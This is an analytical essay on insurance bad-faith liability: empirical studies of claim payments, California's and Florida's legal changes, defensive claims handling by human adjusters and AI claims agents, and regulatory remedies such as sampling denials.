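Much of the evidence that courts punish honest refusals comes from decisions that Alan Sykes reviewed in 1996. According to Tennyson and Warfel's summary of his review in *First-Party Insurance Bad Faith Liability* (2008), some courts found bad faith even when the insurer had reasonably suspected fraud or the claim was reasonably debatable. The paper also describes an Arkansas case in which an adjuster told a business after a fire that the tax authorities might ask why its insurer had paid $75,000 for lost inventory when the business's own financial statement listed $23,000. The jury apparently took this as a threat and awarded $5 million in punitive damages. The state's highest court reversed the award in 1984 and ordered a new trial under a much stricter standard.

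A collection of bad decisions cannot show how often courts err, because it leaves out the cases they got right. In the Arkansas case, the appeal also corrected the mistake, so the insurer paid for an appeal and a second trial instead of paying $5 million.

The fairly debatable defence lowers q by blocking extra damages whenever the insurer had a reasonable argument for refusing the claim, but it also blocks them for some people whose claims were valid. In the invented figures below, courts order benefits on 10% of refused valid claims and 4% of refused invalid ones, with or without the defence. The defence halves the chance of extra damages on valid claims and cuts it by three-quarters on invalid ones.

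| | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extra damages, valid claim | 10% | 5% |
| Chance of extra damages, invalid claim | 4% | 1% |
| Smallest award that deters refusing valid claims | $85,000 | $170,000 |
| Largest award before the insurer pays invalid claims | $235,000 | $940,000 |

The defence makes it much easier to avoid overpayment, but awards must double to keep deterring wrongful refusals. The usual limit under *Campbell*, $90,000 on a $10,000 claim, is too low to do this, because refusing a valid claim would still save the insurer $10,000 and cost it only $6,000 on average. The defence also disadvantages people with valid but debatable claims, as it did Roger Bellville in Iowa.

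### What insurers pay under different laws

Several studies have found that auto insurers pay more where the law on bad faith is stricter. The studies of first-party claims mostly look at uninsured motorist coverage, which pays policyholders injured by uninsured drivers. Their data come from surveys of closed claims conducted by the Insurance Research Council (IRC), a research group funded by insurers.

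Browne, Pryor and Puelz (2004) made the first such comparison in *The Effect of Bad-Faith Laws on First-Party Insurance Claims Decisions*. They used claims that more than 60 insurers closed in 1992, including some from 15 states that did not recognise a bad-faith remedy. After adjusting for the injury, the use of lawyers and other differences, they found that insurers paid more where the remedy existed, both for economic losses and for pain and suffering. The increase was larger for claimants without lawyers. This suggests that some of the extra money corrected underpayment, because these claimants are the easiest to underpay. But insurers might also overpay them to keep them from hiring lawyers.

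In a paper published by NAMIC, the insurers' trade association, Tennyson and Warfel compared nearly 6,000 claims from 1997. After similar adjustments, they found that payments were 12.4% higher in states that let policyholders sue for bad faith in tort. The amounts people claimed did not differ significantly. They conclude from differences between paid claims in the two groups of states that fear of liability discourages insurers from challenging doubtful claims.

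| Share of paid claims | Tort states | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer requested an exam by a doctor it chose | 4.1% | 14.8% |
| Insurer's own staff audited the medical bills | 33.2% | 22.9% |
| Police report from the scene | 79.2% | 84.8% |
| No visible injury at the scene | 70.0% | 62.4% |
| Worst injury was a sprain | 69.1% | 60.7% |

Claims professionals treat a missing police report, an invisible injury or a sprain as a warning sign of fraud. Tennyson and Warfel infer that insurers in tort states let more suspicious claims through. But most people with sprains are not lying, and the same pattern would appear if insurers in other states were refusing honest people whose injuries are hard to prove. The gap in medical exams is also ambiguous, because insurers can use an exam to expose fraud or to wear down a claimant.

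The states also differ in other ways. New York and New Jersey, for example, treat bad faith as a matter of contract and have no-fault auto insurance, which could affect how often insurers order exams. Tennyson and Warfel checked that the patterns held among claims of similar size, but the numbers in the table don't include the fuller adjustments behind the 12.4% figure.

*Does the Threat of Insurer Liability for "Bad Faith" Affect Insurance Settlements?* (Asmat and Tennyson, 2014) uses the dates on which states adopted tort liability to separate the law's effect from permanent differences between states. Its survey data cover accidents in 42 states from 1972 to 1997, a period in which 27 states followed California in adopting tort liability. Settlements rose in states that adopted it, relative to states that did not, and insurers became less likely to underpay. The effect showed little sign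 of fading. This is the best evidence that the law itself caused the higher payments, and the fall in underpayment counts against the view that the increase was all waste. But the surveys recorded what people claimed and what insurers paid, not what insurers owed, so the study could count an insurer's justified reduction of a padded claim as an underpayment.

### Telling the two explanations apart

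A 12% increase in payments could come from fairer treatment or weaker screening. In the hypothetical example below, 100 people each claim $10,000, and 80 of the claims are valid.

| | Before the law | After, with fewer wrongful refusals | After, with less screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid claims paid (of 80) | 70 | 79 | 70 |
| Invalid claims paid (of 20) | 5 | 5 | 14 |
| Total paid | $750,000 | $840,000 | $840,000 |

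A researcher with only the totals could not tell the last two columns apart. The 1997 survey also omits outright refusals, the main subject of first-party bad-faith law, because it includes only claims on which insurers paid something.

Separating the explanations would require experienced adjusters to rework random samples of paid and refused claims from before and after a change in the law, without knowing which state or year each came from. An insurer with an AI claims agent could run a cheaper experiment. It could take 1,000 claims for which independent adjusters have already established the answers, and have the agent handle them all under its Iowa instructions and then again under its Washington instructions. If the agent pays more under the Washington instructions, the insurer can count how many of the additional payments went to valid claims. The result would apply only to that agent,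 not to insurers generally.

Fraud makes it harder to say what counts as underpayment. Crocker and Tennyson argued in 2002 that an insurer that cannot verify injuries may do best to pay less than a dollar for each extra dollar claimed. If it pays 60 cents, someone who adds $1,000 of imaginary treatment gains only $600, which may not be worth the trouble. RAND's *How Big Is the Price Tag for Excess Auto Injury Claims?* had earlier estimated that about a third of the auto-injury medical costs submitted to insurers appeared to be excess, which suggests why they would want such a strategy. But a policyholder who really needed the extra $1,000 of treatment loses $400. Bad-faith law makes the strategy risky for insurers. If payments rise after a change in the law, the increase might reflect both better treatment of honest claimants and a higher return on padding claims.

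### California's experiment with third-party suits

California had a different kind of liability between its Supreme Court's decisions in *Royal Globe* (1979) and *Moradi-Shalal* (1988). It let injured people sue the other driver's insurer for unfair claims practices. RAND's *The Effects of Third-Party, Bad Faith Doctrine on Automobile Insurance Costs and Compensation* studied what happened to claims during that period. Lehmann (2019) reports its main figures in *Oregon Should Reject Third-Party Bad Faith*, a paper for the free-market think tank R Street.

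In 1978, 30% of California's claims for vehicle damage also included a claim for bodily injury, compared with 21% in other states. By 1988 the figures were 46% and 27%. If California's rate had grown in proportion to the other states' rate, it would have reached about 39%. Total payments for injuries rose, but the average payment fell.

Lehmann reads the lower average as a sign that many of the new claims were dubious or worth very little. Small claims are easy to pad, but people also abandon them when an insurer resists, because no lawyer will take them. The threat of a second lawsuit may have encouraged claims for fake neck injuries, or it may have made it worthwhile to claim for real ones. Only medical evidence on the additional claims could show which happened.

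The fall in payments after 1988 is just as hard to interpret. According to a summary by California's court administrators that Lehmann cites, insurers were paying claimants 29% less within five years than they would have under *Royal Globe*, and 35% less within ten. In a news report on Consumer Watchdog's site, an opponent of reviving the suits warned that they would quickly raise insurance rates. Jamie Court, speaking for a consumer foundation, replied that insurers could pay more and charge less because their profit margins had grown by 400% in a decade. If Court's figure is right, policyholders did not receive all of the savings.

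These results are weak evidence about first-party law. An injured stranger has no contract with the insurer. Letting him sue the insurer directly gives it a reason to favour him over its own customer. The California court gave this conflict of interest as one reason for ending the suits.

### Florida before and after 2023

Florida's bad-faith statute dates from 1982 and covers both first-party and third-party claims. According to the Florida Senate, a person who plans to sue under it must first give the insurer 60 days' written notice, during which the insurer can pay or correct the problem. But paying in that period did not stop a third-party suit under judge-made law. Lawyers for injured people could therefore send a demand with a short deadline, hope the insurer missed it, and then pursue the insurer for a verdict above the policy limit.

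The IRC estimated in 2018 that third-party bad-faith law had added $7.6 billion to Florida's auto claim costs over 12 years, or about $630 million a year. Claims Journal reports that the estimate is based on a comparison with New York, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, where claim trends were more stable and regulators handle most allegations of bad faith. The comparison attributes the difference in trends to bad-faith law, but Florida's doctors, lawyers' advertising or roads could also have caused it. The comparison also cannot show how much of the money went to people with real injuries.

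Florida enacted HB 837 in March 2023. An insurer now avoids a third-party bad-faith suit if it offers the policy limit or the amount demanded, whichever is less, within 90 days of receiving a claim with enough evidence to support the amount claimed. Negligence alone is not bad faith under the act, and claimants and their lawyers must also act in good faith when they make demands and set deadlines.

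The 90-day period protects insurers against artificial deadlines, but it could also encourage some overpayment. If an injury is worth $7,000 and the claimant demands the $10,000 policy limit, the insurer can remove the risk of a much larger judgment by paying $3,000 too much.

A drop in premiums or lawsuits since 2023 would be weak evidence about the effect of the bad-faith provisions, because the same act also cut the time limit for most negligence suits from four years to two and barred most plaintiffs who were mainly at fault from recovering anything. Lawyers also filed a wave of suits just before the act took effect, which distorts counts from before and after. A better test would compare settlements under policies with $10,000 limits and policies with $1 million limits. The other reforms affect both groups, but the threat of a verdict above the limit matters mostly for the $10,000 policies.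 If the bad-faith provisions reduced overpayment, settlements for injuries of similar severity should have fallen more under those policies than under the $1 million ones.

### Who pays for higher settlements

Insurers eventually pass much of the cost of claims on to customers, but the effect of bad-faith law on premiums has been hard to detect. *How Does Tort Law Affect Consumer Auto Insurance Costs?* compared household spending on auto insurance before and after several kinds of legal change. Spending fell by 12% after states repealed no-fault insurance, but bad-faith reform had no measurable effect.

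This is compatible with the 12.4% increase in payments, because uninsured motorist coverage is only one part of an auto policy. If it made up 5% of the premium, a 12.4% increase in its cost would add about 0.6% to the bill, which a household survey could easily miss.

The effects may be larger in home insurance. According to Lehmann, the IRC estimated that claim costs for Washington homeowners rose by $190 million in the two years after the state let policyholders seek triple damages. Lehmann presents this as evidence against third-party suits, but the IRC's report concerned first-party claims. Like the Florida estimate, the Washington estimate doesn't separate overpayments from money that insurers had previously withheld.

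### Defensive handling by a claims agent

An insurer handles a claim defensively when it acts to reduce its legal exposure rather than to reach the correct result. The clearest evidence of this concerns human adjusters.

| Form | Evidence | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Paying doubtful claims | Consistent with higher payments in tort states, but not proved | Other policyholders |
| Extra routine checks | In-house audits were more common in tort states | Other policyholders |
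| A person signs every denial | Reported at Cigna, but not as a response to bad-faith law | Other policyholders, and claimants if it adds delay |
| Delay | Settlements were faster in tort states | Claimants |
| Hedged letters | Conjecture | Claimants |
| Records written for court | Conjecture | Claimants and regulators |

Paying a small, doubtful claim without investigating it often saves the insurer money. If an investigation costs $300 and 10% of $1,000 claims are invalid, investigating saves at most $100 per claim in payments. If 35% are invalid, it saves up to $350 and is worth doing, unless the risk of a lawsuit over the investigation adds another $100 to its cost. Paying is defensive only when that legal risk changes the decision. A claims agent would make the policy easier to exploit than human adjusters do, because it applies the same threshold every time. Someone who discovers that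 it never questions claims below $1,000 can submit many for $990. An insurer can limit this by investigating a small random sample of claims below the threshold.

An insurer worried about procedural bad faith might have an adjuster sign every denial its agent drafts. If the adjuster has no time to disagree, her salary is an added expense that gives the claimant no more protection. Her signature could even hurt the claimant in court by making an automated decision look considered.

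Bad-faith liability may discourage insurers from delaying claims. Asmat and Tennyson (2016), in *Tort Liability and Settlement Failure*, found that uninsured motorist claims settled significantly faster in states that treat bad faith as a tort, perhaps because delay is a common ground for a bad-faith suit. But an insurer that fears blame for a poor investigation more than for a late payment might welcome an agent that asks for one more document to make the file look thorough.

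**Hedged letters.** California requires a denial to state every reason, so an insurer's lawyers may want its agent to list every exclusion that could apply. Suppose the homeowner with the burst pipe receives a letter citing nine exclusions, though the agent relied only on the one for slow leaks. She may dispute corrosion and faulty installation and never send the plumber's report that would win her claim. The insurer could instead have the agent put the deciding reason first, with the fact that would reverse the decision, and list any secondary reasons separately.

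A long file note used to be some evidence of care because an adjuster had to spend an hour writing it. An agent can write the same note in seconds for every claim. If the insurer also tells its agent never to record doubts, its files will look better in court, but its auditors will lose the easiest way to find doubtful denials. A judge who gives weight to the length or polish of such records will encourage insurers to produce more of them.

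Tennyson and Warfel also worry that insurers will follow the strictest state's rules everywhere because separate procedures for each state are expensive. Software makes them cheap, so an AI agent can pay a debatable claim in Washington and refuse an identical one in Iowa. A claimant's treatment could therefore depend more closely on her state's law than it did with human adjusters.

New legal standards may cause the most caution in their first few years. Asmat and Tennyson (2016) studied 5,879 claims from surveys in 1977, 1987 and 1997. Among policyholders who sued, the likelihood of a trial rose by over 20% in the first states to adopt tort liability, then fell to more than 10% below the level in other states by 1997. They favour the explanation that neither side could predict how courts would apply the new rule until enough cases had clarified it. Only 467 of the claims led to lawsuits,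 so the exact size of these changes is uncertain. If courts adopted Schwarcz's proposal on automated denials, disputes would probably show a similar early rise, and insurers might overpay to avoid becoming the test case.

### Remedies that change the balance

**Capped damages.** Some states limit the extra damages rather than when courts can award them. Colorado's 2008 law allows extra damages of twice the benefit that the insurer unreasonably refused, plus the cost of litigation. If each side spent $5,000 on lawyers, losing a dispute over a $10,000 claim would cost the insurer $40,000. The insurer would have no reason to pay an invalid claim unless q exceeded 25%, but it would also profit from refusing a valid claim whenever the chance of liability was below 25%.

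Tennyson and Warfel prefer Maryland's law, which caps damages at the policy limit, allows no punitive damages and limits attorney's fees to a third of the actual damages. They think it compensates policyholders fully with little distortion. It may fully compensate policyholders who bring a case, but the insurer keeps the money it owes to those who don't.

**Cure periods.** A cure period like Florida's 60 days lets an insurer fix an honest mistake without a lawsuit, which is cheap and quick when an agent can reread the file the same day. But it also lets an insurer refuse claims freely and pay only the people who send a formal notice. If 5% of wrongly refused policyholders send one, the insurer keeps 95% of the money it owed them. A legislature could prevent this by requiring the insurer to correct the same error in everyone else's claim before the cure counts. That would have been a huge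 task with paper files, but an insurer can search an agent's records for every denial that relied on the same mistaken rule.

**Safe harbours.** A state could exempt an insurer from punitive damages if an independent auditor had tested its agent and found few wrongful denials. This would reduce the pressure to pay invalid claims and give insurers a reason to look for errors they might otherwise prefer not to find. But D would fall to zero for any fault the auditor missed. With a 10% chance of liability, refusing a valid $10,000 claim would then cost the insurer only $1,500. A safer version would keep full compensation for the policyholder's own losses, end the exemption whenever the insurer changed the agent's instructions without a new test, and exclude claims where the policyholder had pointed out the error and the insurer ignored her.

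Regulators could avoid the need for very large awards by sampling an insurer's denials to estimate how many were wrongful. Suppose an insurer denies 20,000 claims a year, each for $10,000, and the regulator has independent adjusters reassess a random 400 of them. If 24 of those denials were wrong, an estimated 1,200 of the 20,000 were wrong. The regulator could then penalize the insurer for all 1,200, even though most of those policyholders never complained.

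A penalty of twice the amount withheld, applied to every wrongful denial, would give the insurer the right incentive on debatable claims. Refusing a $10,000 claim that is 60% likely to be valid would cost it $12,000 on average, so it would pay. Refusing one that is 40% likely to be valid would cost it $8,000 on average, so it would refuse. The penalty in this case is $20,000 per wrongful denial. The earlier example needed an award of about $152,000 to have the same effect because the insurer could count on most denials going unchallenged.

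The estimate would need a margin for chance, since a sample of 400 with 24 errors is consistent with roughly 740 to 1,660 wrongful denials. Reviewers' mistakes could also inflate it. If they wrongly marked 3% of correct refusals as errors, they would add nearly three percentage points to a true rate of 6%, and the insurer would owe about $11 million in penalties for refusals that were correct. That averages $600 for each correct refusal, far too little to make paying an invalid $10,000 claim worthwhile. But the insurer's customers would eventually pay much of the $11 million. The regulator could have two adjusters review each file separately and count an error only when both agree, though this would miss some real errors.

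Such a penalty would not by itself repay anyone outside the sample. The regulator could order the insurer to rework the other 19,600 refusals, starting with those that resemble the 24 errors. States already regulate auto and home insurance, so they could do this there, although most would need new legislation to impose penalties this large.
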